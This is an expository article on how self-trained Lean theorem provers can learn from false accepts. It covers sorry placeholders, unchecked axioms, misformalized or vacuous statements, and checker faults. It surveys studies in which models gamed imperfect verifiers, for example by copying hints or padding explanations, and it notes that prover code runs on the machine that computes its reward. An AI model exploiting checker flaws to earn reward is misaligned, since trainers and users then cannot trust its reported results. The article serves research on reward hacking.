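# Wrong statements and proof-checker faults in self-trained theorem provers

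## How a theorem prover trains on its own accepted proofs

Automated theorem proving is the field of computer science that builds programs to find mathematical proofs. Much recent work in it uses large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of text. The model writes a candidate proof in a formal language, and a second program, called a proof assistant, checks every step. Proof assistants are older than language models, and mathematicians also use them without AI to check statements and proofs they type in themselves. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Papers in the field call both programs "theorem provers", but strictly speaking the prover is the language model that writes the proofs.

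Because the proof assistant checks proofs automatically, trainers can turn a prover's own output into training material without anyone having to read it. The prover attempts many problems, the proof assistant accepts some of the attempts, and the trainers use those to train the next version. A false accept is an attempt that passes the check without proving what the trainers wanted proved. Sometimes these occur, and the prover then learns from them too.

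### A theorem in Lean

The following theorem shortens an example from the tutorial for Lean:

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro hp
  exact hq
```

Everything before `:=`, apart from the theorem's name, is the statement. It says that for any propositions p and q, given a proof hp of p and a proof hq of q, both p and q hold. `by` opens the proof, which consists of two tactics, commands that build parts of a proof automatically. The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The first tactic applies this rule and supplies hp for the first half, which leaves q to prove. The second tactic supplies hq, which completes the proof.

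The Lean tutorial defines tactics as instructions for constructing a proof term, an expression in Lean's underlying logic. Strictly speaking, the proof is this term, which in this case is `And.intro hp hq`. In Lean's logic, every theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking a type, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains for newcomers. A small body of code, called the kernel, can do this. The front end surrounds the kernel. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the front end's stages, in which a parser turns characters into syntax trees, macro expansion replaces shorthand, and elaboration translates the result into the core logic. Tactics, error messages and warnings are also part of the front end.

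This division of labour is the main reason for trusting proof assistants. A tactic may be a long and complicated program with mistakes in it, but the kernel checks the term it produces, so a mistake in a tactic does not by itself let a false theorem through. The Lean manual makes this argument, and the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* extends it to AI. The language model and the search program around it can be arbitrarily faulty, because the kernel, which is only a couple of thousand lines long, re-checks the final term.

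An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof and that later proofs may use. Anyone can declare a new one, and Lean cannot check that it is consistent with the others. Lean's *Axioms* illustrates the danger with a two-line file that declares falsehood as an axiom and then derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel makes no error, because 2 = 5 does follow from a falsehood. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, which allow one to treat equivalent propositions as equal (`propext`), to pick an element from any non-empty type (`Classical.choice`), and to treat related elements as equal after forming a quotient (`Quot.sound`).

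Another axiom that matters a good deal for training is `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. A user who does not yet have a proof can write the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean fills the gap with this axiom. Lean warns that the declaration uses `sorry`, but the file still compiles because a warning is not an error. This lets a person or a program test whether a statement is well formed before anyone has proved it. It also means that a file can compile even though its theorem has no proof.

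### One round of expert iteration

Training in rounds on accepted output is usually called expert iteration. A clear example is Goedel-Prover, an open-source prover from February 2025 that newer systems have since overtaken. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) published the whole procedure and the data in *Goedel-Prover*. They assembled 1.78 million formal statements without proofs. Their own models had translated 1.64 million of these from ordinary-language problems, and the other 140,000 came from Lean Workbook, an earlier collection of formalized problems, mainly from an online mathematics forum.

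1. The current prover writes 16 complete proofs for each statement, with no feedback from Lean while it writes. For the first round the team used an existing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL.
2. The Lean compiler checks every attempt.
3. For each statement with at least one accepted proof, the team keeps one. If Lean has accepted several, they pick one at random.
4. They add the new proofs to those of earlier rounds and fine-tune a base model on the accumulated set, which yields the next prover.

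The fourth step always starts from the same base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, not the previous round's prover, so only the collection of proofs carries over between rounds. False accepts can build up because any that enter the collection can stay there and influence later provers. Because of the third step, if fifteen attempts at a statement fail and a checking fault lets the sixteenth through, only the sixteenth enters the training set.

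Sixteen attempts at each of 1.78 million statements make about 28 million attempts, too many for people to review. Lin and colleagues generated them in 6 hours on 64 H100 graphics processors and checked them in another 10 hours on 8,000 ordinary processors, with each check taking roughly ten seconds of processor time. Fine-tuning took less computation, about 12 hours on four H100s for one pass through the data.

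The team began with 140,000 translated statements alongside Lean Workbook and reached 1.64 million in the seventh round. The number of solved translated statements grew from 72,400 in the first round to 915,700 in the eighth, mostly because the team added new statements. Between the fourth and sixth rounds, while the translated set stayed at 882,000, the number solved rose only from 425,800 to 443,200. When the set nearly doubled in the seventh round, the number solved doubled to 887,700. A team that wants more training data from this loop therefore has good reason to look for more statements quickly.

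The acceptance filter is the whole test that a proof must pass before trainers reward or keep it. The kernel is one part of the filter. The rest is ordinary software that trainers write or configure, and their configurations differ. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, describes a training set-up that ignores warnings as long as compilation and verification succeed. Unless another part of the filter catches `sorry`, an unfinished proof then gets the same reward as a finished one.

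### Reinforcement learning with the same check

Many teams follow expert iteration with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. For a statement x and a candidate proof y, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) defines the reward as

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) likewise gave a reward of 1 for a verified proof and 0 for any other. The reward formula refers to whether y proves x, but a training program can compute only whether its acceptance filter passed y. The two presumably agree on nearly all attempts, but training uses the filter's result even when they differ.

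Lin and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on top of Goedel-Prover, with a reward of +8 for an accepted proof and −8 for a failed one. Before this training, the model used Lean's `try` tactic, which runs another tactic and carries on whether or not it succeeds, 1.5 times per proof on average. Afterwards it used `try` 5.16 times per proof. Under a related method, which trains on pairs of one correct and one failed proof, the average rose to 10.89. The team connected this with "reward hacking", which means earning reward in ways that the trainers did not intend. The proofs were still valid despite the extra uses of `try`, so these were not false accepts. The example shows only that training can push a model towards unintended habits, and that this pressure acts on whatever the filter accepts.

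Later work gets more detailed signals from the same source. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) splits each attempt into tactics and uses Lean's elaboration to mark the steps that are locally sound and the first one that fails. This gives the model some credit for a partly successful attempt, whereas a single verdict would give it none. It also makes part of the reward depend on Lean's front end, which is much larger than the kernel and is not covered by the kernel's guarantee.

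### Where the statements come from

A prover can generate proofs, but it needs formal statements to prove, and people have not written enough of them because formalizing a problem takes expertise and time. When Lin and colleagues began, only 15,700 of the 140,000 statements in Lean Workbook had published proofs. Another dataset held 107,000 theorems with proofs from Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library of mathematics, but those theorems mostly manipulate advanced concepts and are not much like competition problems. Mathematics in ordinary language is plentiful, though. One public collection, Numina, contained 860,000 problems with answers.

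Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary-language mathematics into formal statements or proofs. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, showed early on that it could supply problems for training a prover. They had Codex, a language model for writing code, translate 3,908 competition problems into Isabelle, and 3,363 of the translations were syntactically correct. Their prover proved 782 of these in a first round and 1,011 in a second. After two rounds of training, its success rate on a separate test had risen from 29.9 to 35.2 percent.

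The same researchers inspected 150 of Codex's translations by hand and judged 38 of them, about a quarter, to be perfect, although 86 percent of the training translations passed the syntax check. If that sample is even roughly representative, most of the statements in the loop were well formed but flawed. The prover still improved. A correct proof of the wrong statement is still correct reasoning, and a model can learn from it how to handle inequalities or remainders. However, the faulty statements mean that the number of accepted proofs exceeds the number of problems solved.

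By 2025 the translators were better and the screening was more careful. Lin and colleagues trained two translation models and had each produce eight formal versions of every problem. Each version first had to compile with `sorry` in place of the proof. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compared it with the original problem four times, and the team kept the version if at least two of the four verdicts were favourable. The two translators passed both tests on 46 and 76 percent of their first attempts. The kernel cannot help with the second test because whether a formal statement matches an English one is not a question in Lean's logic, so the team had to rely on a language model's judgement.

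Researchers commonly test provers on two sets of competition problems, miniF2F and PutnamBench. miniF2F contains 488 formal statements, half for validation and half for testing, from high-school exercises and competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. PutnamBench is much harder and uses problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition for undergraduates. It had 644 problems in Lean when Lin and colleagues used it and 658 in the version that Ren and colleagues used. Researchers usually allow a prover many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if Lean accepts at least one. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover solved 57.6 percent of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 50.0 percent for the best earlier model of its kind. With 512 attempts, it solved 7 problems on PutnamBench. These scores depend on the same kind of check as the training reward, so a fault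 common to both checks will raise both the score and the reward, and it won't be apparent from the benchmark results.

### The claim and its three conditions

Researchers often present this arrangement as free of reward hacking. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) remark in passing in *FormalRewardBench* that, with proof assistants, "verifiable rewards are cheap and scalable without reward hacking issues". Their paper is about a different weakness, which is that a hard problem gives the model no signal until it finds a full proof. There is a real argument for the common view, since a model can win over a human rater or another language model with confident prose, but prose has no effect on a kernel's verdict. Lecture notes from MIT describe that verdict as an "unambiguous success criterion" for AI, in contrast with the vague feedback available in informal mathematics.

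On the Lean community's discussion forum, GasStationManager (2025) wrote in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that taking reward straight from the checker is fine if the checker is perfect, but that otherwise a model with enough room to explore will find the flaw. One participant in the wager *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, considers interactive theorem proving the best domain for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. He still expects models to cheat in it, because reinforcement learning has produced models that cheat elsewhere.

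Both sides can agree on what the kernel does. It establishes that a given term proves a given formal statement from given axioms. For an accepted proof to be what the trainers wanted, three things must hold:

- the formal statement says what the original problem meant;
- the proof uses only permitted axioms;
- the software really checked this proof of this statement, and checked it correctly.

The Lean manual strictly separates the meaning of a statement from the validity of its proof. A person can check the meaning of a single famous theorem. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof runs to hundreds of pages but whose statement is short, so a human reader need only confirm that the Lean version expresses it faithfully. No one does this for 1.78 million statements. Some will be misformalized, meaning that they do not say what the original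 problem says. Some will be vacuous, meaning that their hypotheses contradict each other (for example, x > 1 and x < 0), so any conclusion follows. Even a benchmark can contain such errors. Lin and colleagues first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, but reduced the count to seven after a discussion with the benchmark's authors revealed that one was misformalized, though the proof assistant had worked correctly.

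The axioms can be checked mechanically with an axiom audit, which lists every axiom that the finished theorem depends on and compares the list with an allowed set, normally the three standard ones. The ordinary signs of success do not replace this audit. The usual editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but according to the Lean manual, they appear even when the proof relies on an earlier result that someone left unfinished with `sorry`.

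In practice, how much software the trainers must trust to check a proof depends on how they run Lean. If they export the finished proof term and have a separate program check it, they rely on little beyond that checker and the machine it runs on. Otherwise, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, they also rely on the parser, the elaborator and the other parts of Lean outside the kernel. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. One reason for caution is that tactics are programs, and a Lean file can define new ones and run them as it compiles, which lets it perform arbitrary actions on the machine. Unless the trainers isolate that step, a prover's attempt runs code on the same computer that determines its reward.

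## How false accepts build up over training rounds

How much false accepts matter depends a good deal on how hard the statements are, as a simple model shows. In one round of expert iteration, the prover makes n attempts at a formal statement, treated as independent for simplicity. Each attempt has probability p of being a sound proof of what the problem meant and probability q of being a false accept. Otherwise, the filter rejects it.

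All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p − q)^n, so the chance that the filter accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − p − q)^n.

Among the accepted attempts, the expected share of false accepts is

q/(p + q).

The second formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the statement more likely to enter the training set, but do not change the probability that its proof is false. The formula also holds when trainers keep one accepted proof at random, as Lin and colleagues did for Goedel-Prover.

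Suppose that one attempt in a thousand hits a fault in the filter, whatever the statement, and that the prover makes 16 attempts. On an easy statement, where each attempt has probability p = 0.2 of producing a sound proof, the filter accepts at least one attempt 97 percent of the time, and about 0.5 percent of what it accepts is false. On a hard statement with p = 0.0005, it accepts at least one attempt 2.4 percent of the time, and about 67 percent of what it accepts is false. The fault is equally common in both cases, but false accepts make up a larger share on the hard statement because sound proofs are rarer there.

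In the extreme case, p = 0, everything the filter accepts is false, however small q is, and extra attempts only raise the chance of a false accept. This case covers every misformalized statement, since no proof of it proves what was meant, and also correct statements that the prover cannot prove. With q = 0.001, the chance of at least one false accept is 1.6 percent after 16 attempts, 40 percent after 512, and above 99.9 percent after 8,192, the most that Ren and colleagues allowed per problem on miniF2F.

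Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same share in different notation and test the prediction on mathematics in ordinary language. Their filter checks the final answer, so a typical false accept is a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, and human experts re-marked a random sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28 percent false for problems that took two attempts, 35 percent for those that took three or four, and 49 percent for those that took five to eight. A proof assistant should have a far smaller q than a check on final answers, so only the direction of this result applies to provers. Language models that re-marked the same solutions missed many of the errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Lin and colleagues used for the different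 task of screening translated statements, judged only 12.6 percent false in the hardest group.

In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20 percent of the problems, which makes p roughly zero for those problems. A model that made two attempts per problem matched the wrong answer on 4.3 percent of the corrupted problems, and one that made sixteen matched it on 28.1 percent. Fitting the formula to the two-attempt result gives q ≈ 0.022, which predicts about 30 percent at sixteen attempts. The close match is probably partly luck, because the two figures come from separately trained models and q surely varies between problems.

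### Sampling only the unsolved statements

It makes sense to drop statements that the prover has already solved, because it learns little from another proof of an easy statement. In the expert iteration behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues had the current prover attempt the challenging problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. However, dropping solved statements also removes the ones on which false accepts are rarest.

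The table tracks 1,000 copies of the easy statement and 1,000 of the hard one through three such rounds. The prover makes 16 attempts at each unsolved statement, the trainers keep one proof for each solved statement, and p and q stay constant.

| Round | Easy statements attempted | Hard statements attempted | New proofs kept | False accepts among them | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 996 | 21 | 2% |
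| 2 | 28 | 976 | 50 | 16 | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 953 | 23 | 15 | 65% |

The number of new false accepts hardly changes after the first round, but their share of newly accepted proofs rises because the prover runs out of new sound proofs. The effect on the accumulated training set is much milder. After three rounds, 51 of its roughly 1,070 proofs, or 4.8 percent, are false. But two thirds of the proofs of hard statements are false, and those are the proofs from which trainers hope the prover will learn something new.

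A real prover improves between rounds, which raises p and counteracts this enrichment. A statement at p = 0.0005 may reach 0.05 after some training, which lowers its false share to 2 percent. The prover will probably also solve it soon, which removes it from the pool. The remaining statements are those for which p is still tiny and the misformalized ones, which can leave only through a false accept.

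Something similar can happen when trainers choose problems for reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues used only problems for this stage that were challenging but that their fine-tuned model could solve. If a problem counts as solvable whenever the filter accepts a proof, it counts even when all its accepted proofs are false.

### One proof per statement, and duplicates

In the first round of the example, the filter accepts about 3,240 attempts, of which 32, or 1 percent, are false. Keeping only one proof per statement cuts the false accepts to 21 but doubles their share to 2 percent, because it mostly discards extra sound proofs of easy statements. However, it also prevents a prover that has found a trick from adding sixteen copies of it for one statement.

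Choosing the shortest proof rather than a random one would favour false accepts if exploiting a fault in the checker took fewer lines than a valid proof.

Removing duplicates helps when false accepts are more repetitive than sound proofs. Suppose the filter accepts five different sound proofs of a statement and five copies of one trick. Removing the extra copies lowers the false share from a half to a sixth. To find duplicates across statements, trainers would have to compare the proofs alone, because each file contains a different theorem and so no two whole files match. Even then, repetition is weak evidence of a trick, because one call to a tactic for routine arithmetic may validly prove thousands of easy statements.

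### When the false share grows

Training on false accepts makes the prover more likely to produce them, but on a single statement it does not by itself raise their share. Suppose that training worked perfectly and the next prover reproduced exactly the mixture of attempts that the filter had accepted. Its chance of a sound proof would be p/(p + q) and its chance of a false accept q/(p + q). On the hard statement, the chance of a false accept would leap from one in a thousand to two in three. But the false share was already two in three, and further rounds would leave it there. Training that moved the prover only part of the way towards this mixture would multiply p and q by the same factor, so the share would again stay fixed. (This is an average. If the team keeps one proof, that proof is either sound or false.)

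The false share grows further if and only if something learned on other statements raises q by a larger factor than p. If training multiplies p by a and q by b, the ratio q/p changes by a factor of b/a. Suppose each round makes honest proofs of the easy statement 1.5 times as likely and a trick ten times as likely. After two rounds, p has risen from 0.2 to 0.45 and q from 0.001 to 0.1, so the false share has risen from 0.5 to 18 percent. q also has more room to grow, since p cannot rise more than fivefold from 0.2.

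A fault in the checking software is the most worrying possible source of false accepts, because the same few lines of proof may trigger it on any statement. Skill at valid proofs also transfers between statements, but each new theorem still needs its own argument. Exploiting a contradiction in one statement's hypotheses transfers less well. A prover may learn to look for contradictions, but this produces false accepts only where the hypotheses conflict.

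*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop very close to expert iteration, with computer programs in place of proofs. The team built training sets of 1,300 programs for competitive-programming problems and varied the fraction that passed every test. The rest were ordinary failures, included deliberately, with no shared trick for the model to learn. The starting model solved 20.4 percent of 470 held-out problems. Training on an entirely correct set added 7.39 percentage points, a half-correct set added 3.59, and a quarter-correct set added 1.89. The benefit was almost exactly proportional to the correct fraction, so the incorrect programs had little effect of their own.

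The same team also trained a model to write complete video games. A lenient check accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 passed a strict check that the game launched without errors. One round of training on candidates that passed the strict check raised the rate of clean launches on unfamiliar kinds of game from 8.8 to 13.6 percent, and three rounds raised it to 42.2 percent. One round with the lenient check and the same number of examples left the rate at 8.6 percent. The team ran the lenient check for only one round at this model size, so the experiment can't show whether the share of false accepts would have grown in later rounds.

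Zhou and colleagues also found that going from 8 to 32 attempts per programming problem added 1.62 points with a strict filter but made no measurable difference with a lax one. Wrongful rejections did much less harm than false accepts. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs from the training set made no measurable difference, while replacing a quarter of the set with false accepts lowered performance by 1.58 points. This suggests that trainers who are unsure about a class of proofs should discard them. The advice is less safe for hard theorems, because the experiment kept the number of examples per problem fixed, whereas a hard theorem may have only one accepted proof, and discarding it would leave none.

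### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Two 2026 papers directly examine how training shifts a model towards false accepts. Both study reinforcement learning, not expert iteration, and neither involves formal proofs.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical analysis. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check. They assume a fixed check that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, and they treat training as smooth gradient ascent on the acceptance rate. (They use p and q for different quantities, so what follows translates their result.) Let A = p + q be the total acceptance rate and s = q/(p + q) the false share, both now taken over all prompts. For the correct, falsely accepted and rejected responses, let the vectors g, h and r be the directions in which the model's parameters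 would move to make each group more probable. Then log(q/p) changes at the rate

A(1 − A) [(h − g)·(g − r) + s‖h − g‖²].

The false share grows when the bracket is positive. The term with s is never negative. It arises because false accepts contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as their share grows. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours false accepts over correct responses. This corresponds to the transfer condition above, since it depends on what else changes when the model learns to do the task properly.

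Their simplest example has one prompt and one response of each kind, which reduces the rate to (1 − A)(q − p). The more common kind of accepted response therefore grows relative to the other. With the values used earlier, the false share would grow on the hard statement and shrink on the easy one. Idealized filtering would leave both shares unchanged.

In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues set the initial acceptance rate at two thirds and varied the starting false share. When the false share started at 10 percent, acceptance and correctness both improved. At 30 percent, correctness rose at first and then fell, while acceptance kept rising. At 50 percent, correctness fell throughout. These thresholds are not general, because changing only the features of the rejected responses made the decline come earlier or prevented it.

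The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The check looked only at the last pair, and every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for that pair. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56 to 98 percent, and all five runs moved in the same direction. Copying the hint passes the check on every prompt, so the trick transfers fully to new prompts. The setup is artificial, however, because the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint beforehand, and most accepted answers were already wrong when reinforcement learning began.

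In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been taught this. The model had to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. There were 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out the true reasons exactly. The team could therefore train the model against a degraded check and still score every explanation correctly. They tried seven kinds of degraded check, training for 150 steps with each.

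One check tested whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but not whether all of them were necessary. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features where three were enough. By the end of training, this check gave a score of 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. A check whose copy of the policy lacked one rule did no visible harm, and the true scores in two runs were 0.875 and 0.840. It was wrong about some requests but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Random errors did harm only at higher rates. When the check misread each feature with a probability of 5 percent, the true score still reached 0.821, but at 15 percent it ended at 0.678.

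Padding, like copying the hint, works on nearly every case, which fits the transfer condition. The size of the harm is much less certain. In the original set-up, training with the sufficiency check lowered the true score by 0.218 points compared with exact training. In ten further runs on another software framework, Arunkumar and colleagues found losses between 0.017 and 0.096 and could not explain the difference. One model barely exploited the check at first but clearly did so when they gave it a better start, and its loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A more capable prover may therefore be more vulnerable to the same fault.

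### What carries over to expert iteration

Expert iteration has the same basic problem, because it also treats sound proofs and false accepts alike. A further result from Moya and colleagues also applies. They prove that the training record alone, however detailed, cannot reveal whether false accepts exist, because the record would be identical if every accepted response were correct. A rising count of solved theorems is therefore no evidence that the filter works. Some outside information is needed, and in their digit task a modest amount helped a lot. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, and used the results to correct training, correctness reached 95.2 percent.

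The speed of the decline does not carry over. Both papers use reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with others on the same prompt, and Moya and colleagues divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes extra weight. Each success gets a weight of 1 if half the attempts pass, but about 5.6 if only one in 32 passes. Ren and colleagues used 32 attempts per theorem in their reinforcement learning, so under this formula a lone false accept on a hard theorem would have a strong effect. In a loop like Goedel-Prover's, it would be one training example among hundreds of thousands. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from rejected attempts, whereas expert iteration drops them. When Zhou and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning, wrongful rejections began to harm the training signal because they penalized correct programs.

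Zhou and colleagues cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) for the finding that reinforcement learning stays within 2 percentage points of a clean baseline when up to 15 percent of the verdicts are wrong. But the experimenters redrew the errors at random on every pass through the data, so the model had no pattern to learn. A fault in a proof checker, by contrast, will usually give the same wrong verdict each time the same trick appears.

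## How a formal statement comes to say the wrong thing

A misformalized statement gives the prover a different problem from the one the trainers intended, and the kernel correctly checks proofs of that different problem. If the translation is too weak, the prover can prove it with less work than the original requires. If it is vacuous, a proof usually takes only a few lines. If it is false, no valid proof exists and the prover wastes its attempts.

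### Statements that are too weak

The simplest way to weaken a problem is to leave part of it out. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns the sides a, b and c of a triangle. Contestants must prove an inequality and then determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the first task:

```
theorem imo_1983_p6 (a b c : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c)
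    (h₁ : c < a + b) (h₂ : b < a + c) (h₃ : a < b + c) :
    0 ≤ a^2 * b * (a - b) + b^2 * c * (b - c) + c^2 * a * (c - a) := by
  sorry
```

The example comes from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which audited five Lean benchmarks. A version from Harmonic, a company that builds theorem provers, adds the missing half, that the expression is zero exactly when a = b = c. The statement without this condition still takes real work to prove, and there is no shortcut.

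A missing requirement on the answer can leave almost nothing to prove. Lean checks assertions and has no way to pose a question, so a translator must turn "determine all real x with x² − 4 = 0" into an assertion. One option is to claim that a set of solutions exists:

```
theorem roots : ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0 :=
  ⟨{x | x ^ 2 - 4 = 0}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The second line is a complete proof, because it gives "the set of all x with x² − 4 = 0" as the answer and the rest holds by definition. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe this shortcut and propose requiring an explicit list, so that the prover has to supply 2 and −2. This works only for finite answers. Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. If the translator writes "such an n exists or no such n exists", the law of excluded middle (`Classical.em` in Lean) proves the statement without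 showing which half is true.

Smaller omissions can have the same effect. One exercise in ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate textbook problems, is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. One Lean version omits the requirements that p be prime and that it divide 312, so the prover can choose p = 1. The subgroup then contains only the identity element, so it is normal.

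The order of "for all" and "there exists" matters just as much. In *FIMO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate a problem about an arbitrary set X of 10,000 integers, none divisible by 47. The problem asks for 2,007 members of X such that a − b + c − d + e is never divisible by 47 when a, b, c, d and e are chosen from them. GPT-4's first version claimed only that some suitable X exists. A prover could pick numbers that all leave remainder 1 on division by 47, and the expression would always leave remainder 1 as well. After feedback, GPT-4 made the claim about every X, but it still used natural numbers where the problem has integers.

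Translators more often avoid the difficulty with questions by writing the answer into the statement, for example "x² − 4 = 0 if and only if x = 2 or x = −2". The prover is then given an answer that a contestant would have to discover. *Discover and Prove* (2026) lists this as one of three recurring faults in benchmarks, alongside weakened goals and premises that contestants do not have.

It also requires the translator to know the answer. Hirtz and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, 300 competition problems without their solutions. In a single pass, it wrote a specific answer into 72.6 percent of the translations that compiled. A second language model rejected 147 of the translations, 84 percent of them at least partly on the grounds that the statement was false. No human checked these verdicts, but a translator that guesses the wrong answer does turn a question into a false statement.

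### Vacuous statements

CombiBench is a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. One of them concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, meaning that N is the shortest shift that leaves the word unchanged. In an earlier version, the translator expressed minimality by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. But zero is a natural number, and shifting any word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no word could satisfy the condition. A cut-down version shows the consequence:

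```
theorem nonsense (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N') : 2 = 3 :=
  (hmin 0 hN (fun z => by simp)).elim
```

Here W assigns one of two letters to every position. The proof applies the minimality condition `hmin` to zero, which gives the false claim that zero is not a period, and derives 2 = 3 from that contradiction. The statement's actual conclusion, about how many words of a certain kind W contains, follows in the same way. Restricting the condition to numbers N' greater than zero is enough to repair the statement, and the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected it.

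Another contradictory translation starts from an inequality about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ. The original problem uses aₙ₊₁ to mean a₁, so that the last number has a neighbour. The translation requires all n + 1 entries to be in strictly increasing order and the last to equal the first, which is impossible for any n above zero.

The same omission can make a theorem vacuous or false, depending on where it occurs. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, concerns a sequence in which the terms a_d, summed over the divisors d of n, equal 2ⁿ for every positive n. The prover must show that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits "positive". Mathlib counts no divisors for 0, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1 and the theorem is vacuous. If the translator had omitted "positive" only from the conclusion, the theorem would have been false, because the hypothesis would not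 constrain a₀ but the conclusion would require 0 to divide it, which happens only when a₀ is 0.

### False statements

Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, predicted that a new benchmark of that name would contain many errors. The benchmark has 325 problems, and Ren and colleagues had just released it with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Another participant, Niels Voss, found mistakes in the first three problems he looked at. One of them, in condensed form, was this:

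```
theorem remainder (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) :
    (∏ k ∈ Finset.range (p - 1), (k ^ 2 + 1)) % p =
      if p % 4 = 3 then 4 else 0 := by
  sorry
```

The original problem multiplies k² + 1 for all k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. It claims that dividing the product by p leaves remainder 4 if p has the form 4m + 3, and remainder 0 if p has the form 4m + 1. Voss pointed out that the prime 2 has neither form. The `else` branch in the Lean statement includes 2, and for p = 2 the product is 1, which leaves remainder 1.

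The theorem would still be false with an extra hypothesis that p is not 2, because `range (p - 1)` runs from 0 to p − 2 instead of from 1 to p − 1. For p = 7, this gives a remainder of 2, but the statement requires 4. The original is also wrong as worded for p = 3, because a remainder on division by 3 cannot be 4.

If a source statement is false, a faithful translation of it will be false too. Rute found this problem in ProverBench's first algebra problem, which fails for polynomials of degree 0 and 1. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collects 227 statements from four university textbooks and flags 18 that are false as written or lost their context during extraction.

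A wrong number system can also make a true theorem false. FIMO includes a problem about finding all positive integers k and n for which 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The only answer is k = 2 and n = 4, where 49 − 81 = −32 divides 32. A Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote declares k and n as natural numbers:

```
theorem pairs (k n : ℕ) :
    k > 0 ∧ n > 0 ∧ 7 ^ k - 3 ^ n ∣ k ^ 4 + n ^ 2 ↔ k = 2 ∧ n = 4 := by
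  sorry
```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 49 − 81 is 0, and 0 does not divide 32. The formal problem has no solutions, and the theorem is false.

### Lean's arithmetic conventions

A function in Lean must return a value of the right type for every input, including inputs where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Lean and Mathlib use default values in those cases.

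| Expression | Type of number | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3 | natural | 0 |
| 1 / 4 | natural or integer | 0 |
| 2 / 0 | natural, integer or real | 0 |
| 5 mod 0 | natural | 5 |
| √(−1) | real | 0 |

These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent. A formal theorem about division can include the hypothesis that the divisor is not zero. Errors arise when a translator copies a problem's notation but leaves out conditions that a human reader would take for granted.

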